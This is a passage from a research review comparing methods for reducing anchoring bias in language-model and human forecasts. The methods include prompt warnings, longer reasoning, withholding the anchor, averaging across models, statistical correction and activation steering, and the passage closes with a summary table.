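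The improvement lasted at least two months and extended to contexts the training had not covered. But the percentages are averages over three biases, so the effect on anchoring alone could be larger or smaller. In *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation Through a Digital Game*, Adame, Valacich and colleagues also found an immediate benefit from both a game and an ordinary slideshow.

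A language model doesn't carry a lesson from one fresh prompt to the next, so such training can only be imitated, in one of two ways. One is to change the model itself, as Huang and colleagues did by training their two small models further on conversations without anchoring. The share of anchored comparison questions stayed the same in both models, but the share of anchored random-number questions fell from 29.0 to 25.0 percent in Llama and from 35.0 to 27.5 percent in Qwen. According to the paper's appendix, these figures count the questions used for the further training at their original scores, which would dilute any improvement.

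The other way is to explain or name the bias in every prompt. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, added a sentence asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to be aware of a particular bias while choosing the better of two texts. They tested six biases but not anchoring. The most relevant is the bandwagon effect, in which the model follows a stated majority opinion. With the reminder, GPT-4 chose the text the majority supposedly preferred in 14 percent of cases, down from 21 percent, and GPT-3.5 did so in 26 percent, down from 52 percent. The reminder made little difference to how often the models favored a text because of its position in the list, so its success with one bias is weak evidence that it would work on another.

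*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found that naming anchoring in the prompt did not help gpt-oss-120b, but the questions were about invented quantities, so the model had little to use except the anchor.

#### Warning a buyer about the seller's tactics

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested a more specific warning in simulated price negotiations. One model played the seller and another the buyer, and they bargained twice over each of 161 items from online listings. In the first condition, neither had instructions about anchoring. In the second, the seller was instructed to open with a price above its target. In the third, the seller did the same, but the buyer was told about the tactic in its prompt.

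The main measure is the buyer's utility. It is 1 if the buyer pays its target price and 0 if it pays an assumed maximum, which is 70 percent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. The table shows how much utility the buyer lost when the seller used the tactic, compared with the first condition.

| Buyer | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
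| Llama 3 70B | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

For one apartment in the data, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550. A loss of 0.38 would mean paying about $270 more. The warning reduced the loss by about a sixth in GPT-4o and by half in Qwen2.5. It worked better than the warnings in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where no warned group differed significantly from the unwarned one.

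However, this warning gave the buyer useful information. A buyer who learns that the seller is deliberately opening high can infer that the seller will accept less, which is a good reason to offer less. The buyer also learns which direction to correct in, and motivation helped people in Simmons and colleagues' experiments when they knew that direction. The results support telling a model what is wrong with a particular number, but are weaker evidence about whether a general reminder that anchoring exists would help.

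### Longer reasoning

Some psychologists attribute anchoring to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. If something similar holds for language models, reasoning models should anchor less than other models. Studies have found conflicting results on whether they do.

The two reasoning models were the least anchored in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, but their size may explain this. Takenami and colleagues made a closer comparison using QwQ, a reasoning model developed from Qwen2.5 and the same size. Without a warning, QwQ lost 0.26 to the seller's tactic and Qwen2.5 lost 0.41, a significant difference. In the other pair, the reasoning model o1 did no better than GPT-4o, with losses of 0.40 and 0.38. When the prompt revealed the tactic, both reasoning models lost significantly less than their counterparts, so o1's reasoning helped only when it was told what to correct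 for.

The negotiated price also depends on skills other than resistance to anchors. In a sample of 50 negotiations where the buyer knew of the tactic and the opening price was the same, o1 reached a lower price than GPT-4o in 35. But o1 also paid less when the seller did not use the tactic, so part of this advantage probably comes from better bargaining.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, the October 2026 study of seven models, finds no benefit from reasoning. It compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. It also varied the reasoning limit from 0 to 8,192 tokens. Each question had versions with and without the biasing information, and the model chose an answer on a numbered scale. Answers moved toward the anchor by an average of 16 percent of the scale, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale.

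Anchoring did not reliably decrease as models reasoned for longer. Across all six biases in the study, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the difference was not significant.

#### Why the results differ

Huang and colleagues' benchmark and the October study both include DeepSeek-R1, so different models can't be the whole explanation. The comparison groups differ more. Huang and colleagues compared R1 mostly with far smaller models, while the October study compared it with DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the same company. Both results could hold if R1 anchors less than small models but about as much as V3. The result for QwQ and Qwen2.5 is harder to reconcile with the October study, because each compares closely related models.

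The October study also provides less evidence about anchoring than its 12,350 model calls suggest, since only five of its 30 questions concern anchoring. Its main comparison of reasoning and direct answers pools all six biases, so it could miss a modest benefit for anchoring. The individual scores are consistent with such a benefit, since the least anchored model was Qwen3 with reasoning, at 0.11, and the most anchored was Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, at 0.20.

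Some models also did much less reasoning than the limits allowed. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, and their token use changed little at higher limits. The study therefore shows that raising the limit doesn't reliably increase reasoning, but not what several thousand more tokens of reasoning would do. Takenami and colleagues set o1 to its highest reasoning effort, but this did not help the model without the warning.

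Prior knowledge may matter more than the amount of reasoning. Many SynAnchors questions are about facts a model can work out, such as the water used each year to grow avocados. A model can multiply the harvest by the water needed per tonne to get an estimate that doesn't depend on the anchor. In the negotiations, the buyer has a target price in its prompt and can return to it after a high offer. The October study used invented management scenarios, where a model may have little to reason from except the prompt, which includes the anchor.

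If this is right, reasoning reduces anchoring by producing other evidence, and it should do little when the model has no other evidence to produce. That would agree with the formula for weighting a hint, in which the hint's weight falls as the estimator's own uncertainty falls. It would also explain why Lou and Sun's request for step-by-step reasoning failed, since GPT-4 had no way to look up next Sunday's weather. Researchers could test this by giving one model random anchors, with reasoning switched on and off, for quantities it can calculate and quantities it can't.

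Economic forecasts are between these cases. A model can reason from energy prices and wages to next month's inflation, but no calculation will give the answer. Longer reasoning should therefore help more when the prompt or a search supplies relevant data.

### Restating the anchor

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* also tested an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced the anchor's average effect by roughly 9 percent, or 0.015 from about 0.163. The reduction is less than a sixth of a step on an 11-step scale.

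The reduction appeared on all five anchoring questions, ranging from 0.004 to 0.036, but was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Five questions are too few for a convincing result. Even when all five changes agree, a sign test, which counts only their direction, gives p = 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Five of the seven models showed a reduction, while DeepSeek-V3 showed an increase.

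It is surprising that restating the number would help, because people tend to be more strongly anchored by an irrelevant number when they pay more attention to it. Wilson and colleagues found that copying out five pages of numbers raised students' estimates of how many of their fellow students would get cancer, while copying a single page did not. A model that restates the anchor produces the number a second time, which could strengthen its effect.

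The instruction to restate the numbers may work because it makes the model identify what each one refers to, or because any extra task before the answer has a small effect. Asking the model to restate the names in the prompt instead would distinguish between these explanations. If only restating numbers helps, the instruction could also be used with informative anchors, because unlike "ignore the number", it doesn't tell the model to discard anything. It would still need to be tested on such anchors, since reducing the influence of a good consensus forecast would make the model's forecast worse.

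## Debiasing by changing the inputs or correcting the output

A debiasing instruction leaves the anchor in the prompt and relies on the forecaster to give it the right weight. The alternatives are to hide the anchor, add other numbers, combine several estimates, adjust the finished forecast, or change the model.

### Withholding the number

People can't forget a number on request. Research on hindsight bias has found that people who know a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it, even when they are told or paid to set it aside. Christian and Mazor (2026) cite this research in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* and point out that language models can avoid the problem, because a program can delete the number and send the rest of the prompt to a fresh copy of the same model that hasn't seen it.

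They compared this method with instructions, testing the influence of race and gender instead of numbers. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 made yes-or-no decisions about a person in 65 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan. The table shows the average distance, in log odds, between a model's answer and its answer when the scenario did not mention race or gender. A distance of 1.34 means that the odds of a "yes" differ by a factor of about 3.8.

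| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore race and gender" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "Answer as if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Rewritten scenario in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Answer from a fresh copy | below 1.34 | below 3.85 |

The three instructions partly reduced the average advantage of one group over another, but they moved individual answers further from the blinded ones. Adding a rewritten scenario without race and gender, and asking the model to consider only that version, also failed, with the original scenario still in the conversation. In the last row, the model was shown the answer of a copy that had received only the redacted scenario, and mostly adopted it.

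Removing an irrelevant number from the prompt prevents it from affecting the answer, but it is difficult to remove every trace. After being instructed to ignore race and gender, Qwen and GPT-4.1 wrote prompts for their own copies. Gendered pronouns remained in 78 percent of Qwen's prompts and 33 percent of GPT-4.1's. Similarly, deleting the consensus from a forecasting prompt achieves little if an attached news article mentions it or the model can find it with a web search.

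When a number is part of the question, as in "Will inflation exceed 3 percent?", the model can forecast the inflation rate and its uncertainty without seeing the threshold, and a program can then calculate the probability. If the forecast is normally distributed with a mean of 2.6 percent and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, the probability of exceeding 3 percent is about 16 percent. The threshold can't influence the forecast, but the result depends on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty.

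#### What is lost when the number was useful

Withholding an informative anchor discards evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the market price as the most powerful single input for questions taken from prediction markets. In the experiments described earlier, GPT-5.1's forecasts were much less accurate without the price. Alur and colleagues' system, which could search the news, lost less accuracy.

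The forecaster can recover this evidence by making an independent estimate first and then looking at the number. But seeing the number may lead the forecaster to abandon that estimate, as Claude almost always did with its own T-shirt price after the user expressed doubt and mentioned another price.

A safer procedure is to get the model's estimate without showing it the number, then have a program combine the two. Suppose a model predicts inflation of 3.5 percent without seeing the consensus forecast of 3.0 percent. If the model's past errors were typically twice as large as those of the consensus, and independent of them, the consensus should get 80 percent of the weight. The combined forecast is 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 3.1 percent. Schoenegger and colleagues' early experiment supports this approach, because averaging the models' own forecasts with the human median worked better than showing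 the models the median.

The procedure still needs a good weight, which can only come from past forecasts. It also works poorly when the anchor is last month's figure in a slow-moving series. Without the latest level of consumer confidence, for example, a model has little to base an independent estimate on, so it is better to give it the figure and correct the forecast later.

### Opposed anchors

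If a high number pulls an estimate up and a low number pulls it down, showing both might cancel the effect. There is little evidence that this works in people. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun took the idea from a *Psychology Today* article about gathering information from several angles. They tested it on GPT-4 with the same 12 prediction questions on which their four instructions had failed. The table shows the average answers to six of them.

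| Question | No prediction shown | Low prediction | High prediction | Both predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.00 | 8.73 | 13.52 | 10.07 |
| 8 (temperature in Ottawa, °F) | 68.00 | 60.90 | 75.73 | 68.53 |
| 12 | 3,078 | 2,695 | 3,738 | 3,078 |
| 6 | 234,700 | 381,525 | 522,600 | 453,543 |
| 11 | 16.00 | 19.50 | 22.76 | 22.00 |
| 16 | 6.00 | 9.00 | 11.70 | 10.00 |

On eight of the 12 questions, including the first three in the table, the two predictions were on either side of the unanchored answer, and GPT-4's answer when given both was within 1 percent of its unanchored answer. On the other four, both predictions raised the answer, and GPT-4's answer when given both was 35 to 93 percent above its unanchored answer.

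The single-prediction answers in this comparison come from the prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which makes the improvement look larger on some questions. On question 5, the answers after the high and low predictions differ by 4.79 in the table, but by only 2.03 with the plain prompt.

The choice of predictions may also explain some of the successes. For Ottawa, the predictions were 60°F and 76°F, and their midpoint of 68°F was both the previous Sunday's temperature and GPT-4's unanchored answer. A model that took the midpoint would therefore have appeared unbiased. Even if a model doesn't take the midpoint, the two anchors' effects cancel only if they are equally strong, and Owusu and Feldman found that high anchors often have more effect than low ones.

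Someone has to know the unanchored answer to place two anchors evenly around it, and they could just use that answer instead. Opposed anchors therefore have little use against an irrelevant number that a program can delete. They make more sense when the numbers are real evidence, because a high and a low forecast from a group of analysts give the model a more balanced picture than either one alone. It is unknown whether this makes the model's forecasts more accurate, since Lou and Sun compared the answers with GPT-4's unanchored ones and not with the actual outcomes.

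### Several estimates from one judge

*Measuring the Crowd Within* (Vul and Pashler, 2008) found that people can improve an estimate by making a second one and averaging the two, but that averaging the estimates of different people helps more. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) showed that the gain is larger when people reconsider the question from a different premise. Both studies concern accuracy in general. For anchoring, the method should help only if the later estimates depend less on the anchor than the first one did.

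Jhang tested a version of this in his November 2026 study by asking models for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely it was. A program then calculated the weighted average. With random numbers as anchors, the average log anchoring index of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.946 to 0.338, while that of gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.039 to 0.197. For a true value of 600 and anchors of 400 and 900, this corresponds to the following estimates:

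| Model | One estimate (low anchor, high anchor) | Five weighted estimates (low anchor, high anchor) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 410, 880 | 520, 690 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 590, 610 | 550, 650 |

A plausible explanation for the opposite effects is that a model asked for five estimates has to include values other than its single answer. When that single answer would have been the anchor, the other values move the average away from it. A model that would otherwise answer correctly may include the anchor among its five estimates, which moves the average toward it. For example, if the correct answer is 600 and the anchor is 900, four estimates of 600 and one of 900 average 660.

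But both changes could also be due to chance. The intervals around the single-estimate indices were very wide, and Jhang reports the changes only as descriptive averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the only model for which he formally tested whether the format changed the pull of random numbers, and he found no significant difference.

Five estimates in one reply are also a poor substitute for separate judgments, because the earlier ones are in the model's context when it writes the later ones. In one of Jhang's examples, GPT-6.1 estimated the probability that a birdwatcher drives a truck for a living. It listed 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, and their weighted average was 1.925 percent, close to its direct answer of 2 percent.

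In follow-up experiments on probability problems, asking the model to weight its estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points. So someone who wants several estimates should probably not ask the model to weight them.

A small pilot by Jhang also changed the response scale. GPT-4o-mini gave five estimates for problems with irrelevant high and low anchors. Its average answers under the two anchors differed by 3.27 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 0.87 points, after conversion to percentages, on a scale from 0 to 13. An unfamiliar scale may make a percentage in the prompt harder to copy, but with only four problems per condition, this result is preliminary.

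### Averaging across models or agents

Averaging many forecasts removes errors that differ between forecasters but keeps errors they share. For example, Campbell and Sharpe found that the economists' consensus stayed too close to past values, even though it is an average of many forecasts.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of the error is shared when copies of one model answer the same question. They divide the error of each answer into three parts: the model's overall bias *μ*, an additional error that all its answers to that question have in common, and a random remainder. If a team averages *N* answers, its expected squared error is

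$$\mu^2 + \sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{random}}^2}{N}$$

Averaging more answers reduces random error but doesn't remove the bias from an anchor. Suppose a model would estimate 100 correctly without an anchor, and an irrelevant number raises all its answers by 20. If its answers also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10, one answer has a typical error of √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4. Averaging 25 answers reduces this only to √(20² + 10²/25), or about 20.1.

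The experiment tested 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 529 estimation questions, such as how much of something a country consumes. In the typical model, error shared across copies made up 91 percent of the variation in errors. A team of 30 copies was therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and its typical error was only 1.7 percent lower than that of a single answer. If the errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, it would have been 74 to 79 percent lower.

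These prompts contained no deliberate anchors, so the study does not measure anchoring. But an anchor in the prompt would create this kind of shared error, because every copy receives it. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, and none was a leading commercial model.

Letting the copies discuss their answers did not help much either. After two rounds of revision, their answers had moved 93 percent closer together, but the shared error had barely changed. Copies that revised without seeing the other answers improved at least as much. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite a similar finding in people, whose estimates converge under social influence without becoming more accurate. Agreement after a discussion is therefore no evidence that an anchor has lost its effect.

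#### Different models

Different models share fewer errors than copies of one model do, but still a lot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. If the models are equally accurate, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

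$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

where *r* is the correlation. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 about 2.1.

Mixing models can still be worthwhile. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of forecasts per question among models, and found that taking them all from one model was never best. With five forecasts, the best combination used a fine-tuned model, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, mixing five similarly accurate models reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of copies, but no mixture was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. When one model is much better than the rest, adding the others can reduce accuracy even though their errors differ.

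Anchoring probably depends more on whether the forecasters see the same number than on whether they are the same model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that giving each agent different evidence avoids herding. A team could apply this by showing a consensus forecast to only one agent. Nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces anchoring.

Averaging helps more with the opposite error, moving too far from a market price or consensus, to the extent that the excess movement is random.

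### Statistical correction

Someone with a record of past forecasts can leave the forecaster alone and adjust the result. The slope γ from Campbell and Sharpe's regression shows how far the actual figure tends to lie beyond the forecast, as a fraction of the forecast's distance from the anchor. The correction adds this amount:

$$F_{\text{corrected}} = F + \gamma\,(F-A)$$

For US payroll employment, Campbell and Sharpe estimated a γ of 0.25, using the average of the previous three months as the anchor. If employment growth averaged 150,000 a month over that period and the consensus for this month is 190,000, the corrected forecast is 190,000 + 0.25 × 40,000 = 200,000.

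The correction can fail when γ changes. If forecasters have stopped anchoring, so that the true γ is 0, the corrected forecast will be 10,000 too high on average. If they have begun to over-react and the true γ is −0.1, the best forecast is 186,000, so the consensus is off by 4,000 and the corrected forecast by 14,000. In general, correcting with a positive estimate of γ helps only if the true value is more than half the estimate.

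This condition is hard to meet when γ is as unstable as Hess and Orbe found, which helps explain why their corrections rarely improved the forecasts. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (Ren and Wang, 2025) describes a related problem in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. Weights based on each expert's past errors are unreliable because the samples are small and the error patterns change, so a simple average is hard to beat.

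A cautious user can choose to apply only part of the correction. If the true γ is 0.25 and estimates of it typically miss by 0.25, the best share of the estimate to apply is 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.25²), or one half. In the payroll example, applying half would raise the forecast by 5,000 instead of 10,000.

#### Correcting a model's forecasts

The same formula works for a model that moves too far from the anchor, because γ is then negative. GPT-5.1's forecasts of what companies would say in earnings calls had a slope of about −0.73. If the market price implied 40 percent and the model answered 52 percent, the corrected forecast would be 52 − 0.73 × 12, or about 43 percent. That slope was estimated from the same markets whose forecasts it would correct, so the correction would need testing on new ones.

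A fixed model with a fixed prompt should have a more stable γ than a changing panel of economists, though a new version of the model requires a new estimate. A model can also produce hundreds of forecasts of past releases in a day. But its training data may include the outcomes. Its forecasts will then be more accurate than they would be for future releases, and the estimate of γ will be wrong.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) shows how much memory can distort such records. Douven gave 15 models questions from a prediction market. Across all 208 original questions, the average forecast of the small local models had a Brier score 36 percent worse than that of the large commercial models. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the gap was only 9 percent.

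Douven also used 160 older questions to learn how to weight the models, then tested the weights on those 94 questions. The Brier score improved from 0.313 for the simple average to 0.241. However, always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so most of the improvement could have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. The weights did add some information, since a randomly chosen true statement got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the simple average.

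The learned weights favoured models whose errors differed from the others', and had almost no relation to each model's accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from those models lowered the combined forecast. Such weights depend on each model repeating its past mistakes, and may therefore fail after a model is updated.

A correction that uses only the forecast can do less than one that also uses the anchor. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line from their models' estimates to the true values and applied it to questions left out of the fitting. This removed the models' overall bias but left the errors on individual questions almost unchanged. Such a correction adjusts an estimate of 140 by the same amount whether an anchor of 100 pulled it down or an anchor of 200 pulled it up. Campbell and Sharpe's formula includes the anchor, so it can adjust the two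 cases differently.

### Changing the model itself

Further training could teach a model to disregard irrelevant numbers and give informative ones the right weight. In the only direct test covered here, described in the previous section, Huang and colleagues found that further training had little effect.

Training on real forecasting questions seems more promising, because a model that gives a consensus too much or too little weight will score lower on average. But researchers have mostly measured accuracy. For example, Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, rewarded small models for matching prediction market prices, and their forecasts improved by that measure. A reward like this would be a bad way to teach a model how much weight to give an anchor, because a model that could see the price would get the highest reward by copying it. Rewarding the model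 for predicting outcomes avoids this problem, but the signal is noisier.

#### Steering

Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its internal activations while it produces an answer. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, used a second network to separate the activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They could then strengthen or weaken a single feature.

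The researchers also applied steering to two forecast biases that resemble anchoring only in being systematic. In one case, Gemma read news from the 2008 financial crisis and predicted that the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills would rise, while professional forecasters expected a fall. Strengthening a feature associated with quantitative easing (large-scale bond purchases by a central bank) reversed the prediction. This was a single episode, and the researchers chose the feature after they knew the mistake, so the result doesn't show that steering would improve future forecasts.

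The second test concerned optimism about company news. Weakening a feature for positive sentiment made Gemma classify fewer news items as good. The Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of an investment strategy based on its answers rose from 4.24 to 4.51. Prompting the model to be less optimistic instead reduced the ratio to well below 4.24. Steering may therefore be more precise than an instruction, at least for a bias that corresponds to one feature.

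It is unclear whether anchoring arises in one part of a model. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* traced the effect to a small share of the connections in four models, but these connections start in many layers. The study's method for restoring the unanchored scores would not help as a remedy, because it requires running the model without the anchor, which already gives the unanchored answer.

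A convincing test of training or steering would use Jhang's two descriptions of the same numbers. Training or steering should reduce the numbers' influence when they are described as random, but not when they are described as reliable.

### The methods compared

The table covers the methods from this section and the previous one. Its last column rates only the evidence on anchoring or, for professional forecasts, on under-adjustment.

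| Method | Effect in people | Effect in models | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about anchoring, or an instruction to ignore the number | Little effect when someone else supplies the number | No consistent reduction in GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Moderate for people, weak for current models |
| Incentives for accuracy | Little or none, unless people know which way to adjust | No separate result | Moderate for people, none for models |
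| Explaining where the number comes from or why it misleads | Weaker pull from less informative anchors | Little pull from numbers described as random in GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5; smaller losses for warned buyers | Moderate for both |
| Arguing against the anchor, or setting independent criteria | Clear reduction | Fewer anchored comparison questions, but more anchored random-number questions | Moderate for people, weak for models |
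| Training before the task | Reduction lasting at least two months, averaged over three biases | Slight reduction for random numbers after fine-tuning | Moderate for people, weak for models |
| Longer reasoning | Stronger anchoring under mental load | Conflicting results | Weak |
| Restating the numbers | Stronger anchoring after copying out many numbers | Reduction of about 9 percent, not significant | Weak |
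| Withholding the number | Possible only before the person sees it | Removes the pull completely, but loses information if the number was useful | Strong, because it follows from the method |
| Opposed anchors | Popular advice without a direct test | Worked on 8 of 12 questions in GPT-4 | Weak |
| Several estimates from one forecaster | Better accuracy; effect on anchoring unknown | Lower index in one model, higher in another | Weak |
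| Averaging across forecasters | Consensus still too close to past values | Most of the error remains, because the answers share it | Strong for people, indirect for models |
| Statistical correction | Significant improvement in 2 of 23 economic series, deterioration in 2 | No test on new forecasts | Moderate for people, none for models |
| Steering of internal activations | Not applicable | Changed two other forecast biases in one model | None for anchoring |
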